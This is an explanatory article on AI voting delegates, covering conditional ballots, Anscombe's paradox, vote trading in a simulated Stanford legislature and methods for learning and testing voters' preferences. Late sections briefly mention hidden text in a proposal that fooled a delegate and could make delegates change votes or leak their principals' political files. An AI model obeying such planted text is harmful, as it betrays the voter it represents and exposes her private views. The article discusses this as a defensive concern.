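The alternative is a ballot that accepts conditions, such as the conditional approval ballots studied in *Algorithmic and Game-Theoretic Aspects of Computational Social Choice* (Papasotiropoulos, 2024). On these ballots, a voter can approve the stadium if the rail line passes and disapprove of it otherwise. They resemble CP-nets, but they record which answers a voter approves of in each situation, whereas a CP-net ranks the answers. One counting rule selects the outcome with the fewest dissatisfactions, where a voter is dissatisfied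 with an issue if she doesn't approve of its result given the results on the issues her preference depends on.

In his example, three co-authors decide whether to do more work before a deadline, whether to split their results into two papers, and whether to invite a fourth author. One author wants two papers only if they do more work, and wants a fourth author only if they don't split the results. The others have conditions of their own. The rule selects more work, two papers and no fourth author. The only dissatisfaction, out of a possible nine, comes from an author who has no time for more work.

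Few people would fill in a ballot with 80 conditional entries, but an AI delegate could do it for them. Counting the ballots is harder in theory, because finding the best outcome is NP-hard even if each voter's preference on an issue depends on only one other issue. This means no known method is fast in all large cases, though the problem becomes manageable when the combined network of all voters' links is close to a tree. For the ten propositions on California's 2024 ballot, a computer could check all 1,024 outcomes, so the larger obstacle is probably that public elections don't accept such ballots.

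### When most voters lose on most issues

Problems can also arise when preferences are not linked. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, by Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, illustrates a different paradox with five voters, each of whose views on any one of three issues does not depend on the other two.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues on which the voter wins |
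|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Voter 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Voter 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Result | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | |

Every measure passes, yet Voters 1, 2 and 3 are on the losing side of two issues out of three. In a vote between the whole package and its opposite, NNN, the opposite would win three to two. The paradox is named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in 1976 about how fulfilling the majority's will can frustrate the majority.

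Perfect issue-by-issue delegates would reproduce this result too. Conditional ballots wouldn't help, because these voters have no conditions to record.

The result may not be a mistake. NNN pleases more voters, but YYY matches nine of the fifteen answers in the table and NNN only six, because Voters 4 and 5 agree with YYY on every issue. Which is better depends partly on how much each voter cares about each issue. If Voter 1 cares mainly about Issue 1, Voter 2 about Issue 2 and Voter 3 about Issue 3, YYY gives all five voters what matters most to them. If the first three care mainly about the issues they lost, the majority has a serious complaint.

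The paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the votes across the issues (Wagner 1983, *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*). At most a quarter of all the answers are then on the losing side. For the paradox to occur, more than half of the voters would have to lose on more than half of the issues, which would put more than a quarter of the answers on the losing side. In the table, the average majority is only 60%. Baharav and colleagues extend the rule to voters who give the issues different weights.

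### Priorities and vote trading

Neither a list of answers nor a CP-net records how much the principal cares about each issue. Suppose she wants a new library and a new park, each regardless of whether the other is built, but the budget covers only one. A CP-net ranks getting both first and getting neither last, but it doesn't rank the library alone against the park alone. Boutilier and colleagues note that under stronger assumptions each issue can have a numerical weight, and the weights then determine the choice.

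With weights, voters can also trade votes. In the table above, Voter 1 could offer to vote no on Issue 1 if Voter 2 votes no on Issue 2. Both measures would then fail by three votes to two, so each voter would lose a measure she wanted and defeat one she opposed. If each values the defeat at 5 points and the lost measure at 2, both gain 3 points. If each values the defeat at 2 and the lost measure at 5, both lose 3 points, even though their delegates knew which measures they supported and opposed.

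The trade also affects voters who took no part in it. Voter 3 gets her way on two more issues, and Voters 4 and 5 each lose on two. If each of those answers is worth 5 points to these three voters, Voters 1, 2 and 3 gain a total of 16 points and Voters 4 and 5 lose a total of 20. So two delegates can each serve their own principal well and still leave the group worse off.

According to Lacy and Niou, however, vote trading and sequential voting both prevent the worst results of linked preferences, and legislatures allow both more readily than referendums do. Legislators vote in public and meet again, so they can check whether a trading partner kept a promise, while voters who cast secret ballots can't.

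### A legislature of AI delegates

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes what happened when AI delegates tried to trade votes in a class at Stanford's business school. Each of 30 undergraduates prepared a delegate, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After testing how well the delegates voted on their own, the instructors put them all into a simulated legislature to vote on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most in an earlier survey.

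Each delegate started with 100 tokens and could vote, make public statements, and offer or accept tokens in exchange for a changed vote. On each turn it received the full history, the current count, any offers made to it, the other delegates' active deals and its own balance. Once it accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote. The students could read their delegate's reasoning as it ran, but they couldn't redirect the delegate or veto its decisions.

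One delegate sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student said this trade matched his wishes better than anything else the delegate did. Nobody had told it to trade according to importance, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the trade may have been a fluke. Another delegate voted against its student's preferences on every proposal, failed to make any deals and gave her no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected she had told it what she believed but not how strongly she believed it.

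The most common odd behavior was paying others who were already voting the way the delegate wanted. Hall and colleagues regard this as poor strategy because the money changed no votes. The binding deals might have stopped rivals from buying those votes later, but they found no sign of a coherent plan behind the payments.

The simulation shows what can go wrong in a legislature of AI delegates, but not how often. The class ran it once, with one set of rules, and the reported behaviour consists of a few striking cases. There was no comparison with delegates that couldn't trade, so we can't tell whether trading made the students better or worse off. A delegate that voted against its student might have negotiated badly or misunderstood her from the start. The tokens were worthless outside the simulation, so the delegates had little reason to spend them carefully. Hall and colleagues say they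 don't yet know which of their design choices mattered most, and suggest twenty more runs with deliberate changes to the rules.

A more encouraging experiment is Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents for 69 employees made 186 deals for real goods worth about $4,000 in total, and most participants reported being satisfied. Votes are harder to trade than goods, though, because a bicycle is useful to its buyer whatever other buyers do, but a vote affects the result only if the count is close.

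### What a delegate must know in order to trade

A delegate that trades needs to know the intensity of its principal's preferences, on a scale that allows comparison between issues. Suppose it offers her vote on issue $A$ in return for someone else's vote on issue $B$. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the value to her of getting her way on each. If her preferences are separable and she cares only about the results, the trade is worthwhile when

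$$w_B \times \Delta P_B > w_A \times \Delta P_A,$$

where $\Delta P_B$ is the increase in her chance of getting her way on $B$, and $\Delta P_A$ is the decrease on $A$. An issue she cares about deeply may be cheap to give up if her side is going to win by a wide margin anyway. Paying for a vote that is already secure fails the test because $\Delta P_B$ is zero.

Some voting systems account for how strongly people care about each issue without bargaining. Baharav and colleagues mention storable votes, which let people save votes for later decisions that matter more to them, and quadratic voting, which gives each person a budget of credits to spend on votes. A delegate in either system would still need to know its principal's priorities and estimate where her votes could change the result.

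The delegate also has to know which trades the voter would accept. Links between issues make this harder, because the value of winning one issue then depends on the others. If the stadium voter's delegate traded away its vote on the rail line to secure the stadium, it could bring about her worst outcome. She might also be willing to trade a vote on parking for a vote on libraries but object to selling either for tokens.

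Finally, some positions are limits, which the delegate must not trade for anything. Giving such an issue a very large weight isn't enough, because a good enough offer would still outweigh it. A principal who would never support the death penalty needs a rule that removes the issue from negotiation. Hall and colleagues say that almost none of the students' delegates had information about what their principals would fight for, what they would give up, or where they would refuse to compromise.

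## How an AI delegate learns what its principal wants

A delegate can learn its principal's priorities the same way it learns her positions, by asking her questions and recording the answers. When a new proposal arrives, it uses that record to decide how to vote.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and writes what seems worth keeping into a text document, its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates, joins the ones where it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion for the user without contacting her.

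The wording of a question can change the answer a delegate records. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a proposed ban on social media for children under 15. A parent asked about children's mental health online leans towards the ban, but the same parent leans against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The example is hypothetical, but the difficulty is real because both answers would be sincere and the delegate would store only one.

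### Which question to ask next

A delegate needs to choose its questions well, because most people won't finish a long questionnaire. Smartvote, a Swiss website, recommends election candidates by comparing their answers to 75 questions with the voter's. About 76% of its users leave the questionnaire incomplete, and 34% answer fewer than 30 questions (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications*).

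Information theory measures what an answer is worth. If the delegate expects a yes with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. An answer predicted at 50/50 carries 1 bit. One predicted at 95/5 carries 0.29 bits, because 19 times out of 20 it only confirms the prediction. The University of Zurich's *A Faster Path to Tailor-Made Voting Advice* gives an example. Someone who rejects Switzerland's existing agreements with the European Union will almost certainly oppose joining it, so there is little point in asking.

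A delegate can sometimes learn more by asking about an issue it is less uncertain about, if the answer also helps it predict the principal's other votes. Suppose a ballot has twelve issues. On abolishing daylight saving time, the delegate's prediction is 50/50, so the answer carries 1 bit, but it would not affect any other prediction. On rent control, the delegate expects a yes with 70% probability, so the answer carries only 0.88 bits, but the other ten issues are linked to it. If the principal says yes to rent control, the delegate expects a yes on each of the ten with 80% probability, and if she says no, with 20%. Without asking, it would vote yes on each and be right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. After asking about rent control, it would be right 80% of the time, whichever answer she gave.

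| Question asked | Extra correct votes on that issue | Extra correct votes on the ten linked issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight saving time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rent control | 0.3 | 10 × (0.80 − 0.62) = 1.8 | 2.1 |

The rent control question is about four times as useful, although its answer is easier to guess.

Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It places each person on a two-dimensional political map, which it fits to the answers of candidates who completed the whole questionnaire. If $A$ stands for a voter's answers so far, the algorithm picks the question $k$ that minimises

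$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(y_k = y \mid A) \times U(A, y_k = y),$$

where $U$ is the total uncertainty about the questions that would still be unanswered. In words, it works out how its other predictions would look after a yes and after a no, weights the two cases by their likelihood, and chooses the question that should leave the least doubt.

The adaptive questionnaire was tested by replaying the answers of 290 candidates from the 2019 Swiss election as if they were voters. After each question, the 32 candidates it recommended were compared with the 32 that the full questionnaire would recommend. Smartvote's short version, with 31 questions picked by hand, got about 40% of them right. The adaptive version reached that level after nine questions and got 74% right after 31. Some of the improvement came from predicting the missing answers before matching, which by itself raised the short version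 to 47%.

The method also did well at predicting missing answers, which is what a delegate needs. When the algorithm could choose which person to ask as well as which question, it took about 1,400 questions, or five per person, to predict 80% of the remaining answers correctly. The short version needed 8,990 to reach that level. These figures may overstate how well the method would work for voters, because they come from politicians, who probably hold more consistent views. Always asking the question with the most uncertain answer also worked well, possibly because most of Smartvote's questions concern national politics, where answers tend to be linked. That rule would be less reliable for a local ballot of unrelated measures.

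Sigfrid (2024), in *IRT for voting advice applications*, also developed an adaptive test, for voters who want to stop early and still get a result close to the full one. All such methods need answers from earlier respondents. Smartvote can use its candidates' answers, but a questionnaire on a new subject has none at the start. Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*, tried simulating these answers by asking GPT-4 to respond as a supporter of a given party. The results clustered on the map roughly as the parties do. With this method, the first real respondents still get less suitable questions than later ones, but the disadvantage is smaller.

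An algorithm can also choose only from questions that somebody has already written. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that a questionnaire's designers decide which political disagreements it measures. A conversational interviewer can invent new questions, so it is better suited to finding views that the designers did not anticipate.

In the 2026 experiment by Bachmann and colleagues, users stopped answering questions sooner when the screen showed an artificially high estimate of how accurate their recommendations already were. A delegate that overstates how well it understands its principal may therefore lose the chance to learn more.

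### What the delegate stores

The simplest record of a principal's views is a structured list of answers with the reasons for them. The software copies this list into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it does a task. On a new issue, the model relies on those reasons and on its general knowledge of which opinions tend to go together.

An AI delegate's general knowledge of political groups can be out of date. *Using AI for Political Polling*, published on Schneier on Security, describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as liberals and conservatives would. It did fairly well on abortion and the Supreme Court. On the war in Ukraine, the simulated liberals mostly opposed American intervention and compared it to Iraq, while the simulated conservatives supported it. Those answers fitted the politics of a few years earlier but were wrong.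 Adding more information about each person doesn't always help either. The survey firm Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that it improved predictions of midterm votes but made predictions of Donald Trump's approval rating worse.

A free-text memory like Habermolt's can hold details that no questionnaire covered, such as a family business or a bad experience with a landlord. But the model may still write what it would have written for anyone. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each debate were, with higher scores meaning more similar. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone scored 0.745, and those they wrote after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words, although nearly all the agents had a substantial memory. Longer memories didn't produce more distinctive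 opinions.

The identical openings are hard to explain by agreement among users. The similar opinions may still be accurate, though, since people do agree with one another, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Users could correct their agents, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them, but only eight of 91 users ever revised an opinion. When a user corrected her agent's memory, the change affected later debates but not the agent's existing opinions on similar topics. Low and colleagues recommend splitting memory into separate entries, so that a user can see which entry led to which opinion and fix both.

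*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information is lost when a summary of a person's values replaces her answers. One language model read her past answers and wrote a short description of her values. A second model, trained on other people's answers, then predicted her answers to further questions using the description, the original answers or her demographic details. Each set of predictions was compared with those the model made with no information about her. In four large datasets, the best descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original answers. The answers predict better, but a principal can read and correct a description more easily, so a delegate has good reason to keep both.

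Demographic details added little in most datasets, but in a survey of American political opinions they were more useful than the written descriptions because they included political affiliation. That result is awkward for personal delegates, which have to predict their principals' views better than party affiliation alone does. The best predictions generally came from combining demographic details with written descriptions.

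A written set of principles goes further than a summary because it is meant to guide decisions. A principle such as "companies should disclose risks to their shareholders" applies to proposals that nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't settle what to do when it conflicts with another principle. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. Language models wrote lists of principles to explain the choices, and the researchers then applied each list in different ways. One method had a model read the whole list, and another counted how many principles favoured each reply. The two methods picked the same reply only 73% of the time, when coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Rewriting the principles more clearly raised agreement to 78%.

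Two different models that applied the same principle to the same pair of chatbot replies agreed 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for a model compared with itself. Voting delegates probably have the same problem, although this test didn't involve votes. If a company upgrades the model behind a delegate, some of the delegate's votes may change even though the principal hasn't changed her principles.

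Hall ran into the same sensitivity when he built a second adviser to imitate the proxy firm ISS. He put ISS's principles into a prompt and compared the adviser's recommendations with ISS's on 35 real shareholder proposals. Free Systems, the newsletter of Hall's lab, reports that they agreed on more than 90% with the right prompt. Small changes to the prompt, such as whether it stressed long-term shareholder value or accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed the rate of agreement. Hall doesn't report a test on new proposals, so part of the 90% may come from adjusting the prompt until it fitted these 35. Most principals also don't have a voting record like ISS's to check their wording against.

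People may also endorse principles that don't guide their choices. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI should "respect autonomy", but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that this agreement may not predict people's judgments in specific cases, and suggests testing it with forced trade-offs. A delegate would therefore ask its principal whether she would accept a higher tax to get the transparency she says she wants.

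Fine-tuning stores a person's preferences in the model itself by training it further on her past decisions, which changes the numerical weights that determine its output. The model can then apply patterns that nobody has put into words. Fulay and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning improves accuracy, but they warn that a model trained only on environmental and social proposals might do badly on other subjects. Few people have cast enough recorded votes to train on. A principal also can't read the weights to check what the model has learned about her, or edit them to correct a mistake.

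A statistical model of past votes can be much smaller. In the version that Bachmann and colleagues used in 2026, the record of a person is two numbers, her position $x$ on the political map. Each question $q$ has three numbers of its own, two in $\beta_q$ and one in $\alpha_q$. The predicted chance of a yes is

$$P(y_q = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(x^T\beta_q + \alpha_q), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

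A similar model in the 2024 study filled in 77% of missing yes-or-no answers correctly, compared with 66% for guessing from the average answer. It can predict a principal's view on a question she has never seen if other people have answered it. Without their answers, the model cannot calculate $\beta_q$ and $\alpha_q$, so it cannot predict her view on an issue that is new to everyone.

### One proposal and two kinds of record

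Suppose a city proposes to charge companies 50 cents for every parcel a robot delivers along the pavement, and to spend the money on repairing footpaths. The principal has never thought about delivery robots.

One delegate has a list of her answers and reasons in its prompt. She supported parking charges because people who use the street should pay for it, and opposed a sales tax because it falls hardest on the poor. The delegate applies these reasons to the proposal. The companies use the pavement, which favours a yes, but they may pass the charge on to shoppers, some of them poor, which favours a no. The list has no rule for weighing the two reasons, so the model has to judge. Suppose it votes yes with 70% confidence.

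Another delegate uses the statistical model. Her earlier answers put her at $x = (-1, 0.5)$, which is left of centre and slightly conservative. The city has asked a few hundred other residents about the robot charge, and their answers give $\beta = (-0.8, -0.4)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Then $\beta \cdot x + \alpha = 0.8 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8$, so the probability that she would vote yes is $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%. This delegate also votes yes, but without using either of her reasons.

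If she had mentioned in an interview that her son's business delivers by robot, a language model could take that into account and might switch to no. The statistical model would stay at 69%, because the remark can't be placed on the map. But the statistical model never reads the proposal, so a hidden message like the one that fooled Hall's delegate couldn't affect it. An attacker would have to corrupt the other residents' answers instead.

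### The Stanford class test

Before the students' delegates entered the legislature, Hall and his colleagues tested how well each could vote on its student's behalf, as *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes. The thirty or so students had voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals before the class. The instructors said only that they were collecting preferences and didn't mention the later test.

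In class, each student then taught an agent about their voting philosophy. The software saved the student's responses in a structured file and copied the file word for word into the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, with no fine-tuning. The agents then voted on the ten proposals, and the instructors compared the agents' votes with the students' own.

The agents agreed with their students 62% of the time on average, and two of them matched all ten votes. The instructors had expected most students to give simple yes-or-no answers, but the students came up with other ways of teaching an agent. Hall and colleagues describe five:

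- One student opened with a paragraph on the issues she cared about, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions she noticed that the agent kept returning to them, so she asked for ten questions that it expected her to find really hard. It moved on to gun control and healthcare. Her agent scored ten out of ten.
- Another answered only a handful of questions and then told the agent to argue with him. It challenged his views and now and then summarised what it had learned, so that he could respond. His agent also scored ten.
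- A student who answered just five questions wrote at length on each, with a general rule, its exceptions and the evidence to consult. His rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but he excluded proposals labelled environmental, social and governance (ESG), which he wanted the agent to treat separately.
- One let the agent choose ten questions and then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on other issues. The questions had been too narrow. But the agent also suggested that he wanted transparency without restrictions on companies, which was right and which he had never said.
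- The last skipped the questions. She had Claude read the newsletters she follows and write a statement of her values from them.

Bachmann's algorithm steers away from questions whose answers the agent can already predict. The student who asked for hard questions was doing the same thing manually.

The 62% is better than chance. If thirty agents cast ten votes each, about 186 of the 300 votes were correct, and random voting would get 170 or more right only about once in a hundred tries. But the test can't show that the teaching helped, because Hall and colleagues don't report how the class split. If the average split was 65 to 35, an agent that ignored its student and always voted with the class majority would have scored higher, at 65%.

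They put the chance of getting the two perfect scores by coin toss at about 1 in 4,600. That figure fits 22 agents, but for thirty it would be about 1 in 2,500. Both figures assume a 50% chance of being right, whereas the agents were right 62% of the time. If each had a 62% chance on every proposal, the chance of a perfect ten would be $0.62^{10}$, or 0.8%. Thirty agents would then get 0.25 perfect scores on average, and two or more a little under 3% of the time. So some agents were probably better than others.

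It is less clear why they were better. Hall and colleagues think that hard questions and debate are probably the best approach to pursue, though they want repeated tests. Those two students may have had more predictable views, and the article gives no scores for the other three methods. Nobody measured how often the students would have repeated their own answers a week later, and that consistency limits how well any agent could do. The proposals were new to the agents, but the students had already read and voted on all ten and may have had them in mind while they talked.

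### The privacy cost of a good record

A record good enough for an AI delegate to vote on someone's behalf is also a detailed file on her politics. It may include her reasons, her priorities and the positions she would give up, which would interest an employer, a campaign or anyone who wants to buy her vote cheaply. Where delegates trade votes, a rival who saw the file would know the least she would accept in exchange for hers.

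Removing the principal's name from her answers does little to protect her privacy, because a long questionnaire has far more possible combinations of answers than there are people. Some combinations are common, but few people are likely to match anyone else on all 75 Smartvote questions. A model that can predict most of her answers from a few can also reveal views she chose not to share.

Some records of a principal's preferences are more private than others. Each time the delegate votes, whoever runs the model receives any list or memory in the prompt. In the Stanford class, the students' files passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI models. A position on a map reveals less because it leaves out the principal's reasons, but someone still had to collect the answers used to produce it. Fine-tuned weights are hard for a person to read, but removing a single fact from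 them is also hard.

Sorensen and colleagues propose grouping people, partly for privacy. Their algorithm sorts people into a few clusters and describes the values each cluster shares, so the delegate can store the cluster and discard the personal profile. On the survey of American opinions, eight clusters predicted answers about as well as individual profiles did. Clusters worked less well for moral judgments and ratings of hate speech. Clustering also brings back the problem that personal delegates were supposed to solve, since eight shared descriptions are close to eight party platforms. A model can at least apply the values in these descriptions to new issues, but no single description would fully capture a principal whose views span several clusters.

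The principal could also keep the record herself. Habermolt lets users connect an agent they run themselves, in which case the website stores no profile and receives only what the agent submits. The company that supplies the language model may still see the profile unless the model runs on the user's own computer. Splitting memory into separate entries, which Low and colleagues want for corrections, would also let a principal delete one sensitive fact without starting over.

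Even if the principal's record is stored locally, a delegate can leak it through what it writes. Agents on Habermolt publish opinions, and those in the Stanford legislature made public statements. If hidden text in a proposal can change a delegate's vote, similar text might get it to repeat parts of its principal's file. A delegate that can send out only a yes or a no can reveal far less, and it can show its reasons to the principal alone.

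## How well AI delegates predict votes on unseen issues

To test an AI delegate, researchers hide some of a person's answers, have the delegate predict them, and count how many it gets right. The Stanford instructors did this with shareholder proposals, and their students' agents got 62% right. What we can conclude from a score like that about unforeseen issues depends on which answers the researchers hide and what they compare the score with.

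### What a valid test requires

Suppose a researcher has one voter's answers to 60 questions, ten on each of six topics, and hides twelve at random from the delegate. On average, the delegate still sees eight answers on each topic. If a hidden answer is about capping rents in new buildings, the delegate probably still has the voter's view on capping rents in old ones. A high score therefore shows that the delegate can fill gaps on topics the voter has already discussed, but not that it can predict her votes on new topics. A stricter test would be to hide all ten answers on one topic, give the delegate the other fifty, and repeat this for each topic.

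*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 paper on summarising public opinion, describes a model trained on ten topics to predict how people would rate summaries of opinions. The researchers then tested it on two new topics, flexible working and a ban on phones in schools, with new opinions and new raters. The model's scores still correlated with human ratings, but much more weakly than on the original topics.

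Testing a model on unseen voters is different from testing it on unseen issues. A model trained on half the population's votes on a proposal already has data on the proposal's popularity when it predicts the other half's votes. It would have no such data for an issue nobody has voted on.

A language model's training text may also include a survey's questions, its results and years of commentary. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers couldn't tell whether the models had seen the test's classic tasks during training. The surest remedy is to use issues that arose after the model's training ended. The researcher would record a person's preferences, freeze the delegate, wait for a new measure to come up for a vote, and collect the person's vote before showing them the delegate's.

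A delegate's score should also be compared with a baseline, since always voting with the majority can score higher, as it might have done in the Stanford class. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that older machine-learning methods did only slightly better there than guessing the majority's position. For a personal delegate, the party line is a more important baseline than the majority position.

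People also contradict themselves. If a voter repeats her own answers only 80% of the time when someone asks again two weeks later, a delegate that matches her first answers 68% of the time has done better than it seems. Researchers often divide one figure by the other, which gives 68/80, or 85%. But this ratio can flatter a delegate. If guessing the majority answer is right 66% of the time, then guessing scores 66/80, or 82.5%. With $a$ for the delegate's accuracy, $b$ for the baseline and $c$ for the voter's own consistency, a more informative figure is

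$$\frac{a-b}{c-b} = \frac{68-66}{80-66} \approx 14\%.$$

The delegate has covered about a seventh of the distance between knowing nothing about her and matching her as well as she matches herself.

A delegate can match a voter's answers more often than she matches her own. Suppose she would say yes to some question on nine days out of ten. If she is asked on two separate days, she gives the same answer with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. A delegate that always votes yes for her is right 90% of the time, because it doesn't reproduce her occasional changes of mind.

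### The Brazilian experiment

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) is the most direct test on political proposals. It explores what the paper calls augmented democracy, in which software agents let citizens take part in many more decisions. The data come from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election and repeatedly asked volunteers which of two proposals from the candidates' programmes they preferred. On the site, 267 people made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, or about 33 choices each.

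Researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants in a study. Each training example described a person by age, sex, education, location and political leaning, presented two proposals, and gave the person's choice. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2 was the most accurate, at 76.7%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.4% and Mistral and Falcon at just over 69%. BERT, an older and much smaller model, got 50.8%, about the same as guessing at random.

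The baseline was a "bundle rule", under which left-wing participants always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, for example, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate. In those cases, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

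This is good evidence that a party label misses something, but weaker evidence that the models captured individual views. The researchers split the data by participant, so every proposal in the test could also appear in training. Half of the 8,719 choices were used for training, and each of the 67 proposals appeared in them about 130 times on average, which is enough to learn which proposals are popular. The models were also given only demographic details about the test participants, so an AI delegate using their predictions would vote the same way for everyone of the same age, sex, schooling, town and politics.

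*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the study with fuller appendices but the same models, so its accuracy figures are outdated. The appendices show that when the researchers reversed the order of two proposals, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon generally made the same choice less than 70% of the time. The models also predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives, and college graduates better than everyone else.

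The results for the whole group are more impressive. Gudiño and his colleagues calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. They checked how well a small sample reproduced the win rates among all 267 participants. A sample of 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to roughly 75%. For a sample of a quarter of the participants, the predictions added 7 to 10 percentage points.

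AI delegates can predict a group's vote total accurately while predicting individual votes poorly, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 of 100 voters support a measure, and their delegates mistakenly cast 20 supporters' votes against it and 20 opponents' votes for it, the total in favor is still 60, even though 40 people's votes were cast against their wishes.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests the strongest current models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, on new questions, but again only for groups. It compares them with a small specialised system and measures error as the share of answers that would have to move for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On opinion surveys from families that the small system had trained on, all three had an error of about 6%. On new questions, the error was 4.7% for the small system, 3.7%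 for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so only the gap between systems is informative. That gap widened on the new questions, as one would expect if some of the small system's skill came from familiarity with the surveys.

### Newer models on the same kind of choice

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) come closest to replicating the Brazilian experiment in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families pairs of policy proposals that people in Chile, France and Brazil had already chosen between. The Brazilian data cover 434 adults and, as before, 67 proposals from the 2022 election. This time they did not fine-tune the models. In each prompt, they gave the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale and asked which proposal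 that person would choose.

The newer models did worse. They agreed with people on 57% to 64% of choices in Brazil and 65% to 69% in France. In Chile, where 1,991 adults had made 20 choices each, agreement ranged from 51% to 57% across nine models and three settings. The drop is probably partly because the newer models weren't fine-tuned, since the earlier researchers found that their models always picked the first option without fine-tuning.

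For Chile, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also trained simpler predictors on everyone's first 18 choices and tested them on the last two:

| Predictor | Information about the person | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | none | 50.0% |
| Popularity of each proposal | none | 67.9% |
| Popularity plus demographics | demographic details | 68.7% |
| Two-dimensional map of people and proposals | her own first 18 choices | 66.2% |
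| Language models, twelve set-ups | age and sex, with left–right position in half the set-ups | 53.0–61.4% |

The popularity rule gives each proposal $i$ a single strength $s_i$ and predicts that people choose it over proposal $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

This formula doesn't depend on who is choosing, yet it beat every language model. It also did at least as well as the map, which used 18 of each person's own choices.

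The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because the popularity rule uses other people's choices among the same proposals, and no such choices exist for an issue that is new to everyone. It is fair for the original Brazilian experiment, because those models had also trained on other people's choices among the same proposals. If popularity alone scores 68% in Chile, a score of 70% in Brazil may depend very little on knowledge of the individual. I would want to see the popularity rule run on the Brazilian data before drawing strong conclusions from LLaMA-2's 77%.

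Small edits to the prompt also changed many votes. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of choices across the three countries. In another test, the researchers added a line explaining that 1 on the scale meant extreme left and 10 extreme right. This changed 28.1% of the Chilean choices but raised agreement by only 4.2 percentage points. With two options, every changed choice either fixes a mistake or creates one, so the extra line corrected about 16 choices per hundred and made about 12 wrong.

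These models had only short descriptions of the people they simulated, which Fuentes-Jofre and Candia point out limits how much the simulated people can differ. They also tested only models that anyone can download, which are not the strongest available. A delegate based on a long interview might do better.

### Whether more information about a person helps

A digital twin is a model that answers as one particular person, based on that person's data. The best-known result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), for which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

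This result is encouraging because it suggests that an interview can help predict answers to questions it didn't cover. But although the questions were absent from the agents' records of these people, the General Social Survey has run since 1972, so the language model was probably trained on a great deal of text about how different groups of Americans answer it.

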